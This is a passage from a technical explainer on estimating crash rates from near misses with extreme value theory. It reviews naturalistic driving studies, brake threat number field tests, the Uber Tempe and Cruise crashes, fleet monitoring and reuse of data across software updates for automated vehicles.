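| Drivers | Encounters per year | Chance of a crash | Crashes per year | Near misses below 0.5 s per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 9,990 | 0.000045 | 0.45 | 12.3 |
| Inattentive | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 5.45 | 14.0 |

Inattentive drivers account for one in a thousand encounters but more than 90% of crashes. Two weeks of recording will capture about 385 encounters, with a 68% chance that none involves an inattentive driver. Even a full year of recording adds just five inattentive near misses to nearly 10,000 attentive ones. A generalized Pareto curve fitted to that year of near misses would predict about 0.5 crashes, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.2, when the true figure is 5.45. The fit would still look good, because 14 near misses below half a second is well within chance variation of the 12.3 that attentive drivers produce.

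This is consistent with extreme value theory, in which the tail approaches a generalized Pareto distribution only as the threshold becomes more extreme. Inattentive drivers make up half of the encounters only below a TTC of about 0.4 seconds, and only seven near misses a year come that close. A threshold extreme enough for the theory to work would therefore leave almost no data to fit.

### Crashes without a reaction

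In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (2010), Guo, Klauer and colleagues looked for this difference in data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. Volunteers around Washington, D.C. drove cars fitted with cameras, radar and accelerometers for about a year. The researchers had complete data on 69 crashes and 761 near misses. They counted an encounter as a near miss if someone had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash.

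The volunteers failed to react in 23 of 68 crashes (34%) and in 37 of 760 near misses (5%). In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they failed to react in 9 of 14 crashes and in none of the 377 near misses.

The zero partly results from how the researchers found near misses. A computer searched the recordings mainly for hard braking and swerving, and even its check for a low TTC to the vehicle ahead required braking or acceleration of at least 0.4 g, about 4 m/s². If a driver looked up from a phone to find that the car ahead had already moved off, the search would have missed the encounter unless the driver pressed a button to report it.

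Guo and colleagues argue that the missing reactions don't count against shared causes. They define a cause as something that starts an encounter, such as drowsiness or a wet road, and they found no such factor that was present in crashes but absent from near misses. This definition is reasonable for learning which habits are dangerous. But it doesn't justify extrapolating from near misses to crash rates, because that requires the chance that an encounter ends in a crash, which depends heavily on whether anyone reacts.

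They also used odds ratios to compare how strongly five factors were linked to crashes and to near misses. An odds ratio here is the odds that a factor was present in a crash, divided by the odds that it was present in a randomly chosen moment of ordinary driving. They calculated it for crashes alone and for crashes and near misses together. The last column is for near misses alone, and comes from subtracting the crashes from their combined counts.

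| Factor | Odds ratio for crashes (95% interval) | Odds ratio for near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driver | 7.1 (3.9 to 12.9) | 4.1 |
| Driver busy with a complex task, such as dialling | 5.6 (2.2 to 14.0) | 4.2 |
| Road not dry | 3.1 (1.8 to 5.3) | 1.4 |
| Rain, snow or fog | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.6) | 1.1 |
| Dusk, dawn or darkness | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.3) | 1.2 |

Near misses understate the risk from all five factors, although chance could explain most of the gaps. The clearest gap is for roads that weren't dry. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, there were eight crashes and 334 near misses on dry roads, and seven crashes and 46 near misses on other roads, so the ratio of crashes to near misses was more than six times as high when the road wasn't dry. Guo and colleagues call the understatement conservative, because a factor that raises risk in the combined data should raise the risk of a crash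 at least as much. But an engineer who applied the dry-road ratio to near misses on wet roads would predict too few crashes.

Some types of crash had few or no matching near misses. Drivers who lost control through excessive speed had five crashes and two near misses, and drivers who were reversing had three crashes and no near misses. Conversely, 155 near misses but no crashes involved a slower vehicle ahead travelling at a constant speed.

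The most favourable evidence in the study is a strong linear relation between the numbers of crashes and near misses, with an R² of 0.99 across types of weather and across types of road surface. This gives only limited support, because each regression has few points and ordinary conditions account for most of the events. The R² for road surface is 0.99 even though dry roads had 51 crashes and 654 near misses, while snowy roads had four of each.

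The comparison between drivers is more informative. Across 234 drivers, each additional near miss was associated with a 23% rise in the expected number of crashes. But the model didn't adjust for how far each person drove, and people who drive more tend to have more near misses and more crashes.

Most of the 69 crashes were also trivial. Thirty-six were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police, and only five involved an injury or an airbag deployment. A later Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, is more favourable to using near misses. It combined manual severity ratings with machine learning and concluded that near misses can inform safety models for high- and moderate-severity events.

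### Predicting 14 crashes from 29 near misses

Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud, in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, tested the premise by extrapolating from the 100-Car near misses to the crashes that the same drivers had. They used near misses in which a volunteer almost hit the vehicle ahead, but only 29 of the 384 had radar data good enough to give a lowest time to collision. A generalized extreme value distribution fitted to those 29 values predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, whereas the drivers had 14.

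That interval is much too narrow for a curve fitted to 29 values, so the contradiction is somewhat weaker than it looks. The fitted shape parameter was about −0.10. A value of 0.10 is also plausible for so small a sample and, if the other parameters stay the same, gives about four crashes, which is still far short of 14.

Speed probably explains much of the gap. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all 29 near misses happened at higher speeds. Jonasson and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to selection bias, meaning that the near misses in the sample came from a different kind of driving than most of the crashes. Two crashes at higher speeds are too few to show whether near misses at those speeds predict crashes well.

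In the published version of *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) used two methods, and both showed a "severe discrepancy" between near misses and crashes of this type. To their surprise, they concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving traffic safety. If so, the near misses could be a better guide to serious crashes than these crashes are, but the study has too few serious crashes to check.

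The slides also compare how close near misses came to a crash with how long the driver had looked away. The lowest TTC was unrelated to the time the driver's eyes were off the road within a three-second window. There was a hint of a relation only with the length of a glance that overlapped the critical moment. At least in this small sample, an engineer could not have told from the TTCs alone which drivers were inattentive.

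Jonasson and colleagues describe a more encouraging case. Researchers recorded 43 drivers making 117 trips along a 2.3-mile stretch of US-23 and measured how close each came to crossing the edge of the road. Their fitted curve predicted 12 road departures a year, and the stretch averaged 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. The figures agree if about one departure in seven ends in a recorded crash, which is possible, but the study doesn't estimate that proportion independently.

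### How hard drivers brake

Davis and colleagues show what the premise requires by separating the conditions of an encounter from the evasive action. For a driver following another car, the conditions include both speeds, the gap and the driver's reaction time. Together they determine the minimum braking, b, that prevents a crash. A crash happens if the driver brakes less than that, so

P(crash) = Σ P(conditions require braking b) × P(driver brakes less than b, given those conditions),

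where the sum runs over all levels of b. Recordings of near misses can help to estimate how often each level of braking is required. They can supply the other probability only if drivers in near misses choose their braking in the same way as drivers who crash. An extrapolation can therefore fail even when it describes the traffic perfectly, because it has the wrong model of the driver.

Davis and colleagues applied the idea to five pairs of vehicles on Interstate 94 in Minnesota. In one pair, the driver behind braked at 2.0 m/s² when about 1.9 would have been enough. In another, the driver braked at 5.3 m/s² when about 5.2 was needed. Both drivers avoided a crash by a margin of less than 0.1 m/s², but the second was in much more danger because more people would have failed to brake that hard. Using results from earlier tests of surprised drivers, the researchers put the chance of a crash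 at practically zero for the first pair and 0.138 for the second. The expected number of crashes for all five pairs was 0.142, nearly all of it from the second pair.

This calculation treats the driver's braking as independent of the conditions. Drivers in a braking test are awake and soon notice the hazard, so their braking can't represent that of a driver who is asleep.

Some crashes do fit the premise. In three freeway crashes that Davis and colleagues also examined, the drivers who collided had braked substantially harder than drivers who stopped in time, but conditions required even harder braking. Such crashes could well lie on the same scale as near misses, unlike most of the 100-Car crashes with the vehicle ahead, in which the driver did nothing.

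### Turning near misses into crashes

Crashes and near misses may also differ before anyone can react. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, tested this by simulating what would have happened if the driver behind had been asleep. They used near misses from SHRP2 and ordinary driving from highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, and compared the simulated crashes with reconstructions of real rear-end crashes on German motorways.

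Even with the reaction removed, the crashes based on near misses had substantially different impact speeds from the real crashes. The real crashes also included many more cases in which a fast vehicle caught up with a slower one that it had not been following. Time to collision (TTC) before impact was similar in both groups, so a check based on TTC alone would have missed the difference in speed, which matters most for injuries.

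Part of the difference may be between countries, because the near misses were American and the crashes German. But that can't explain why crashes generated from the German drone recordings also differed from the real ones. Olleja and colleagues conclude that developers need to take great care when using crashes generated from near misses to design safety systems, and that crashes generated from small amounts of ordinary driving are of little use.

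Dozza, in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes*, compares when and where the two kinds of event happen. He combines near misses recorded during everyday cycling with crashes from a database, and estimates a risk for each event from how many people were travelling there at that time. This is fairer than comparing raw counts, which are high wherever traffic is heavy. Even a close match wouldn't prove shared causes, because the same dark junction could produce near misses among alert people and crashes among inattentive ones. Dozza describes the relation between near misses and crashes as "still unknown".

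### Failures of software drivers

Software doesn't get drowsy, but it can fail to react for other reasons. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber had designed it to do so to prevent reactions to false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

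The vehicle was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s. When the system first detected Herzberg, braking at 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. By the time the system recognised the danger, the vehicle needed to brake at about 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road.

Near misses could have revealed some of these faults. The one-second delay applied to other sudden hazards too, so it should have shown up as late braking in less dangerous encounters. Late interventions by operators would have suggested that they weren't paying attention, although a camera pointed at the operator checks this more directly.

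The misclassification was harder to find from near misses. A test vehicle would have had to narrowly miss someone crossing in a similar way, and an analyst would then have needed to know the person's true path. The system's own predictions would have misled the analyst, because they put Herzberg on a collision course only in the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 included a failure that near misses could not have revealed. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software then mistook the collision for a side impact. The car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her forward about 20 feet (6 metres).

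Near misses end without contact, so they can't be used to test what a vehicle does after an impact, however many there are. Waiting for real collisions is impractical. Cruise estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was below one per 10 million miles, the highest rate in that range.

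Software failures are also distributed differently from human inattention. People look away in all sorts of places, so a long enough recording will catch some of them doing it. A software fault may appear only in a particular kind of scene but affect every car in the fleet that encounters such a scene. If testers never drive through one, they will have no near misses from which to estimate the fault's risk.

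### Near misses that the vehicle does not record

An automated vehicle's own log leaves out near misses with road users that the software failed to detect. It can also leave out near misses in which the software detected a person but predicted their path wrongly.

Suppose Herzberg had stepped back two seconds before the vehicle reached her. Bystanders would have seen a narrow escape. The system had not predicted a collision at that point, so an analyst who relied on its predictions would have found no conflict.

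In the mixture example, this would remove the five inattentive near misses from the record. They were already too few to affect the fit. A long enough recording would eventually have gathered a useful number, but more driving doesn't help when the fault that causes the crash also keeps the near misses out of the log. Late detection causes a similar problem, because the log contains only the last part of the encounter and may miss the moment when the road users were closest.

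### Separate fits, independent sensors and perception errors

Engineers can make the assumption that near misses and crashes have the same causes more nearly true by fitting a separate curve to each type of crash, or by adding a covariate that distinguishes driving conditions, as Davis and colleagues suggest. For human drivers, the covariate could be whether a camera shows their eyes on the road. Tarko's Lomax method is related, since it models only the delays of drivers who had failed to notice a hazard.

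Separate fits need enough near misses of each type. In the mixture example, an engineer who identified every inattentive driver would still have only five near misses a year from which to estimate five crashes. The 100-Car study had 380 near misses with a vehicle ahead, but only 48 that involved no other vehicle, although that was the most common type of crash, and none for reversing crashes.

To find near misses that the vehicle did not log, testers can use independent sensors, such as roadside cameras or a second set on the vehicle. They can also reprocess the original recordings, using a person's later positions to work out the earlier path. Whichever method they use, the second system must not fail in the same circumstances as the first. If the vehicle misses 2% of pedestrians and the second system misses 5%, independent errors would leave 0.1% undetected by both. If both systems fail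 in darkness, the figure could be as high as 2%.

With a reliable reference, engineers can measure perception errors directly, even in encounters that were never dangerous. They can count missed objects and changes in classification, and time how long the software takes to recognise that someone is crossing the road. In Tempe, this took 4.4 seconds from the first detection. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² had to begin about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, so the slow recognition left no spare time before the one-second delay began.

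Recognition delay could serve as a surrogate measure, with the crash boundary set at the delay beyond which braking can no longer prevent a collision. Every pedestrian the vehicle passed would then provide data, even at a safe distance. But extrapolating from these delays still assumes that long delays have the same causes as short ones. A system that usually recognises a pedestrian in a fifth of a second may take four seconds only when a bicycle interferes with classification, and no curve fitted to the short delays would predict that.

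For failures after an impact, engineers need a separate estimate:

harmful responses per mile = collisions per mile × chance of a harmful response after a collision.

Near misses may help estimate the first term. To estimate the second, testers have to stage collisions with dummies or simulate them, and include unusual cases, such as a pedestrian trapped under the car.

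## Estimating an automated vehicle's crash rate from field tests

Most of the estimates so far are for a place, such as a junction filmed from the roadside. The maker of an automated vehicle needs the crash rate of one driver, the automated system, across all the roads it uses, so the sensors have to travel with the vehicle. *TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018) is the final report of the project in which engineers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg developed this version of the method.

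Carmakers already used long field tests for emergency braking systems, mainly to check that the brakes stay off when nothing is wrong. An automated vehicle is in control all the time, so its field test has to cover everything it does. Nilsson and his colleagues wanted to predict its crash rate from a test of practical length, and to assess later software changes without repeating the whole test.

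### 250,000 kilometres with human drivers

Professional test drivers covered about 250,000 km of city streets, country roads and motorways, mostly in Germany and Sweden. Radar and a camera tracked the vehicles ahead 40 times a second. At each instant, a computer found the most threatening vehicle in the same lane and calculated the brake threat number (BTN) and time-to-collision (TTC). It then picked the peaks in each measure, at least 30 seconds apart so that one long braking episode would not count several times. This left about 130,000 peaks for BTN and 140,000 for TTC. The researchers checked the most extreme ones against video to remove sensor errors.

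Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson published two analyses of the test in 2017. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* uses BTN alone, and *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* compares it with TTC. Both cover only rear-end encounters in which the test car closes on a vehicle ahead, so they leave out pedestrians, crossing traffic and cars that run off the road.

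The method is meant for automated vehicles, but humans did all the driving because the researchers needed a driver whose crash rate was already known, and no automated vehicle had one. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, says that researchers still need to show that the method works as well when software is driving.

The researchers calculated the known rate from German crash statistics. Vehicles in Germany drove 740 billion km in 2014 and had 2.4 million crashes, about 16% of them rear-end. The researchers halved the number of rear-end crashes, reasoning that each involves two vehicles and only one is to blame. This gives one crash per 3.85 million km.

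The halving looks like a mistake. Every rear-end crash has one vehicle that runs into another, and the 740 billion km already includes the driving of both. The average distance between such crashes is therefore

740 billion km / (2.4 million × 0.16) = 1.9 million km.

Unreported crashes would shorten it further. A factor of two is small compared with the errors in some earlier sections, but it affects which of the estimates below agree with the record.

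### Why BTN did better than TTC

The method failed with TTC. Three automatic selection procedures all gave thresholds close to 2.45 seconds, which left about 1,000 encounters. The fitted shape parameter was between −0.17 and −0.19, so the tail ended before it reached a crash. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval implied that these drivers would never hit the car in front. An analysis of 21,000 km published in 2016 had given the same result.

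BTN gave finite distances between crashes, and some were close to the German figure. Åsljung and his colleagues attribute the difference between the BTN and TTC results mainly to speed. Most of the 1,000 lowest TTCs came from driving at less than 10 m/s (36 km/h), while hardly any of the 1,000 highest BTNs did. The TTC curve therefore mostly described cars approaching one another in slow traffic, where a driver can stop almost at once. The highest BTNs came from faster encounters in which a vehicle had to brake hard.

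TTC data also stop at zero, the crash boundary, which is where the engineer wants to extrapolate. BTN can exceed its boundary of 1 without a crash, so its fitted curve can continue past that point.

TTC is sometimes a good choice. Farah and Azevedo had some success with it for head-on crashes during overtaking. Åsljung and his colleagues suggest this is because an overtaking driver needs a certain number of seconds to get back into lane, so the time left before a collision measures the danger fairly directly.

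The 2016 paper also gives a weaker argument for BTN, which is that measures with a wide tail allow an engineer to calculate a crash rate. A curve with a positive shape parameter gives a crash rate above zero for any vehicle, including one that would never crash, so getting a usable number from the formula is no evidence that the number is right. The better reasons to prefer BTN are that it takes account of speed and braking, and that its estimates bear some relation to recorded crashes.

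### How the threshold changed the answer

The threshold affects how well the BTN estimates match the record. The two 2017 papers used different procedures to choose it and found several values that seemed acceptable. The table combines their results. The second column gives the required braking for each BTN, using the researchers' assumption that a car can brake at 9.82 m/s².

| BTN threshold | Braking required | Estimated distance between crashes | Lower limit (95% confidence) |
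|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 1.7 m/s² | 3.0 million km | 1.22 million km |
| 0.206 | 2.0 m/s² | 1.5 million km | – |
| 0.260 | 2.6 m/s² | 5.7 million km | 0.83 million km |
| 0.337 | 3.3 m/s² | far above 3.85 million km | 3.74 million km |
| 0.351 | 3.4 m/s² | over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km |

The estimates range from 1.5 million km to more than 10 billion km, a difference of over 6,000-fold, even though they all come from the same drivers in the same test. Each confidence interval allows for chance in the data beyond its own threshold but not for the possibility that the threshold was wrong, which is the larger source of uncertainty here.

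The lowest threshold is 1.7 m/s², which is how hard most people brake for a red light. The test drivers had 5,429 such events, or one every 46 km. Only 176 events passed the threshold of 0.337, about one every 1,400 km. The lowest threshold therefore provides plenty of data, but most of it describes ordinary braking.

The low thresholds give estimates close to the crash statistics but fit the hardest braking poorly. Above a BTN of about 0.4, the recorded values deviate from the fitted curve, and with some of the low thresholds a few values fall outside the confidence limits. The high thresholds fit those values well but imply that the drivers would almost never crash. Several of the hardest events were bunched near a BTN of 0.55, where the driver needed about 5.4 m/s², which makes the fitted tail fall off faster.

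Åsljung and his colleagues think the data may contain two distributions, because people may brake lazily in mild situations and much more carefully in serious ones. A curve fitted to the mild events would then overestimate the crash rate. The researchers also point out that their drivers were trained and rested, so their crash rate should be better than average. This is plausible, but one crash per 10 billion km would make these drivers several thousand times safer than the average German driver, which is more than training can explain.

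The previous section suggests another reading, that the hardest events in the data may all come from attentive people, because rested professionals who know they are taking part in a test seldom look at their phones. The national crash statistics also include inattentive people.

The researchers report that all their BTN intervals contain the German benchmark. This is true for a benchmark of 3.85 million km, though the interval for the threshold of 0.337 only just contains it, with a lower limit of 3.74 million km. The intervals for the two highest thresholds do not contain the corrected benchmark of 1.9 million km. The estimates of 1.5 and 3.0 million km are still reasonably close to it.

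For human drivers, an engineer can use the crash record to decide which threshold to trust, but the maker of a new automated vehicle has no such record. It could choose the threshold that best fits the extreme values and report billions of kilometres between crashes. A cautious maker could instead use the lowest of the lower limits, 0.83 million km, but that would be too low to show that the vehicle was as safe as the average driver.

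### How much driving the method saves

The method is attractive because it needs less driving. To show by counting that crashes are at least 3.74 million km apart, a tester would have to drive three times that distance, 11.2 million km, without a crash. Åsljung and his colleagues reached the same lower limit with 250,000 km, a 45th of the distance. Their estimate of 3.0 million km has a 90% interval from 1.22 to 8.38 million km. By their comparison, counting would give a similarly wide interval after five crashes in 15 million km, which is 59 times as far.

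The figure of 45 comes from the threshold with the highest lower limit. The same calculation gives a saving of about 15 times for the threshold of 0.170 and about 10 times for 0.260. Even a tenfold saving could reduce a five-year test to six months.

Counting assumes little more than a constant crash rate, but the extreme value estimate also assumes that the curve keeps its shape from the hardest braking on record to a BTN of 1, where the researchers had no data. An average driver would have about 0.13 rear-end crashes in 250,000 km, so an engineer can learn almost nothing about that part of the curve from a crash-free test of that length.

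### Would software drivers have a simpler tail?

Åsljung and his colleagues expect the threshold to cause fewer problems with automated vehicles. The same software drives every kilometre, doesn't get distracted and should move more smoothly from normal driving to emergency braking than a person does. Its near misses might then follow one distribution instead of two, though the researchers call this uncertain.

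Field-test data could easily have a sharp break between normal and emergency braking. Many vehicles have one program for normal driving and a separate one for emergencies, as the researchers mention. If the first never brakes harder than 3 m/s² and the second brakes as hard as the tyres allow, the break will come where control switches from the first to the second. A curve fitted to the data below the break would describe the normal program, not the emergency one needed to estimate crashes.

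Some failures won't appear in BTN, because how closely a vehicle follows others gives no warning of them. A human driver may have a heart attack, or a vehicle's control computer may fail while its backup is also out of order. Åsljung and his colleagues say engineers must check separately that such failures are rare enough. They think this is easier for a machine than for a person, because the machine's makers know more about what can go wrong and can test its parts one at a time.

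### Tests on real automation

In *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, Morando uses the method to estimate the risk of a collision in steady-state driving with ACC on and with it off. ACC is a simple form of automation, already on the road, that keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers and watches the road.

A comparison of this kind is easier to trust than a crash rate on its own. If the extrapolation overestimates both risks by the same factor, the ratio between them will still be right. But the factor may differ if the tails for software and human drivers have different shapes. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, presumably more often on quiet roads. And because a person is still supervising, the near misses show how safe the driver and the system are together, not how safe the system would be unsupervised.

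Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, used two sets of recordings from automated vehicles at three locations in the United States and Singapore. They fitted a peaks-over-threshold model to conflicts between the vehicles and pedestrians, with covariates that let it vary with conditions, and estimated 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres of automated driving.

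At that rate, the vehicles would hit pedestrians two to three times as often as Americans report crashes of any kind, which is about 1.2 times per million kilometres according to the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. Part of the gap may arise because the locations had far more pedestrians than the average road, and part because the estimate includes light contacts that nobody would report, but these are unlikely to explain all of it. The range is also suspiciously narrow, since a tester counting collisions would need about 70 of them to estimate a rate that precisely.

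Volvo has continued to use BTN. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the method to field data from Volvo Cars vehicles and reported the result as a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. They chose the threshold by optimising several criteria at once. This addresses the weakest point of the 2017 studies, the choice of threshold, and gives engineers less freedom to pick a convenient answer. But any criterion calculated from the near misses can only measure how well the curve fits them. In 2017, the thresholds that best fitted the hardest braking gave the estimates furthest from the crash record.

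Other researchers use the excellent sensors on automated vehicles to record near misses between all the road users around them. Kamel, in *Real-time safety and mobility assessment using extreme value theory modeling*, uses recordings from self-driving vehicles to assess traffic safety in real time, and Anis and colleagues have used Waymo's data in a similar way. There are still few such vehicles, so Kamel's data are scarce and unevenly spread across a city. This work may be useful to a highway department, but a study of this type can find that a street is dangerous without measuring how well the automated vehicle drives, so its results shouldn't count as evidence for or against the vehicle.

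### False emergency braking

An emergency braking system can also cause harm by braking for no reason, because a driver on a motorway doesn't expect the car ahead to stop on an empty road. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) applies extreme value estimation to this problem. The usual field test only counts interventions and judges whether each was hazardous. Since the acceptable rate of hazardous interventions is very low, the test needs an enormous amount of driving.

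A crash boundary doesn't help here, because the road may be empty. Engineers can extrapolate from the system's errors instead. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an assessment from Darmstadt, describes a version in which the error is the difference between how critical the system judged a situation to be and a reference value for the same situation. The engineer fits an extreme value distribution to the errors and calculates how often a very large one should occur.

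For example, a system might brake when it calculates a BTN of 0.8. On a clear road with a true BTN of 0.1, it will brake only if its error reaches 0.7. Errors of 0.05 may occur every few minutes and errors of 0.3 every few weeks. The engineer can measure these smaller errors on every kilometre, including those where nothing dangerous happens, and use them to estimate how often an error will reach 0.7, even if the system never brakes falsely during the test.

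The assumption that small and large events have the same causes is as doubtful here as it was for crashes. Small errors mostly come from noise in measured distances and speeds, but a false emergency stop may come from a radar reflection off a metal bridge that the system mistakes for a parked lorry. In that case the error jumps straight from almost zero to 0.7, and the small errors cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

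*Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, a student thesis from Gothenburg, looks at perception errors directly. Its author trained an object detector on images from the driving simulator CARLA, collected its incorrect detections, compared several extreme value models of them, and examined how the extremes depend on speed. The simulator supplies the true position of every object, so the author didn't need independent sensors as a reference.

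The Darmstadt assessment is fairly favourable to replacing the ordinary test that counts failures with extreme value analysis. It identifies one significant threat to validity, the assumption that the mathematical conditions for extreme value theory hold in a given case. Whether they do depends partly on the choice of measure. The same assumption caused problems with TTC in Sweden and Germany, and with the 100-Car near misses. The assessment leaves it to each user to show that the conditions hold.

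It also objects that the error-based version needs data from inside the system, so a regulator or an independent laboratory could not use it without the maker's cooperation. An outsider can calculate BTN more easily because it requires only the vehicles' positions and speeds, which can be measured with separate equipment.

### Monitoring a fleet after release

Even a vehicle that passes its field test may turn out to be unsafe. A test with 95% confidence will sometimes pass an unsafe vehicle, and roads and traffic change after release. The standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, calls for monitoring throughout a vehicle's life. As Åsljung notes, it doesn't explain how to do this efficiently.

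A monitor that counts crashes can give a warning only after the public has suffered some. A release that should have no more than one crash per million kilometres but actually has five will have about three crashes in its first 600,000 km. A release that just met the target would have three or more in that distance only 2.3% of the time, so the maker would have good statistical grounds to withdraw the release. If near misses gave the same warning in a tenth of the distance, the expected number of crashes before withdrawal would be 0.3.

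Åsljung's fleet monitor tries to give that earlier warning. It works in a repeated cycle:

1. The vehicles record BTN as they drive and send in the peaks.
2. A program chooses a threshold and fits a generalized Pareto curve to the peaks beyond it.
3. It extends the curve to the crash boundary and calculates the mean time between failures, with an allowance for uncertainty.
4. A sequential test compares this estimate with the safety requirement.
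5. If the test finds that the release falls short, the vehicles stop operating. Otherwise they carry on, and the cycle starts again with more data.

The test has to be sequential because the monitor checks the fleet repeatedly. If the monitor used an ordinary 5% test on fresh data every month, a vehicle that exactly met the requirement would have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of being stopped within a year. A sequential test sets a stricter limit at each check, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at the chosen level. Medical researchers have long used such tests to decide whether to halt a trial early. However, stricter limits take longer to detect an unsafe vehicle.

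Åsljung tested the monitor in simulation, on adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. Compared with a monitor that waited for failures, it stopped unsafe versions much sooner and significantly reduced the risk they posed to other people.

The sequential test limits false alarms only if its input estimates are unbiased. In Åsljung's simulated cut-ins, the predictive BTN gave four times as many failures as the retrospective one, so a vehicle that fails once in 2 million km would appear to fail once in 500,000 km. If the requirement were one failure per million km, the monitor would ground a vehicle that was twice as safe as required. Collecting more data would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong result. Åsljung therefore introduced the retrospective version, which reduced risk by a similar amount and was less likely to ground a vehicle that met the requirement.

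The automatic threshold is another likely source of false alarms, and of false reassurance. In the 250,000 km test, reasonable procedures for setting the threshold gave estimates that differed by a factor of thousands. If a monitor resets the threshold at every check, the threshold could move from one part of the tail to another, and the estimate could jump even though the driving had not changed. Fixing the threshold before release would prevent these jumps, but the maker would have to choose it without knowing how the fleet's near misses will be distributed.

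Simulation is also an easier test for this monitor, because the failures come from one program and one kind of manoeuvre, and they develop through a range of BTNs that the monitor can observe. The monitor would not detect that a vehicle fails to recognise pedestrians in the dark. Åsljung recommends a larger field test to check whether the monitor performs as well on real roads. The result matters for the whole industry, since Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) still describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

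### Old data and new software

A fleet that updates its software every few weeks may never collect enough near misses with one version to estimate its crash rate. The maker will be tempted to combine the data from several versions, which can make the estimate badly misleading.

In a hypothetical example, an old version has driven 900,000 km and a new one has driven 100,000 km. Both have a near miss with a BTN above 0.2 every 100 km. The excess over 0.2 follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.08 for the old version and 0.10 for the new one. A crash requires an excess of 0.8.

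| Data | Mean excess | Chance of a crash per near miss | Distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.080 | e^(−10) = 0.000045 | 2.2 million km |
| New version | 0.100 | e^(−8) = 0.00034 | 0.3 million km |
| Both combined | 0.082 | e^(−9.76) = 0.000058 | 1.7 million km |

The combined estimate makes the new version look nearly six times as safe as it is. The new version's 1,000 near misses hardly affect the result because they are outnumbered by 9,000 from the old version.

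An engineer who compared the two versions' near misses before combining them would see the problem. With 1,000 near misses, the mean excess of 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.003, so a difference of 0.02 is very unlikely to be chance. Combining the data is more defensible if the two distributions look alike, but an update may introduce a fault that appears only in one kind of scene, such as a junction with temporary traffic lights. The near misses from the first 100,000 km could then look like the old ones even though the new version is more dangerous.

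Nilsson and colleagues explain why some old recordings can be reused directly and others can't. An emergency braking system is inactive almost all the time, so it barely affects the traffic its sensors record, and an engineer can run the new software on the old recordings to see when it would have braked. But if a new version of a system that drives the car had braked earlier or left a larger gap, the drivers around it would have reacted differently, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next.

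If Uber had removed its test vehicle's one-second pause before braking and changed nothing else, the old recordings would still show how long the software takes to recognise a pedestrian, but not how close the vehicle would come to hitting one, because it would now brake a second sooner.

Evidence about the surroundings also remains fairly reliable after a software update. How often other drivers cut in, and how hard they brake, depends mostly on those drivers, so a maker could keep these figures and re-estimate only how the new software responds. The figures can still change, though, because more drivers will cut in if the updated vehicle leaves larger gaps.

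Some researchers instead ask how much credit a new version should get for the record of the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for this, the latest in a series of studies on software that its makers believe to be an improvement. A simple calculation shows why belief in the improvement matters so much. Say the old record gives 95% confidence that the old version's crash rate was below some limit, and the engineers are 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The confidence that the new version is also below the limit may then be as low as

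0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85%.

To get back to 95%, the engineers would need to be certain that the update had done no harm. They can raise their confidence by testing the update in simulation or on a test track. But a program that works better in most scenes and worse in a few can pass many such tests, and near misses recorded with the old version can't reveal a fault that the update introduced.

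## Checking forecasts against automated vehicles' crash records and simulation

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for researchers to count some kinds of crash directly. Researchers could therefore test a forecast from near misses against the same automated driver's later crashes, which was impossible when Volvo and Chalmers ran their field test. For crashes still too rare to count, engineers can use simulation with statistical methods that produce events an ordinary simulation almost never would.

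### Waymo's crash record

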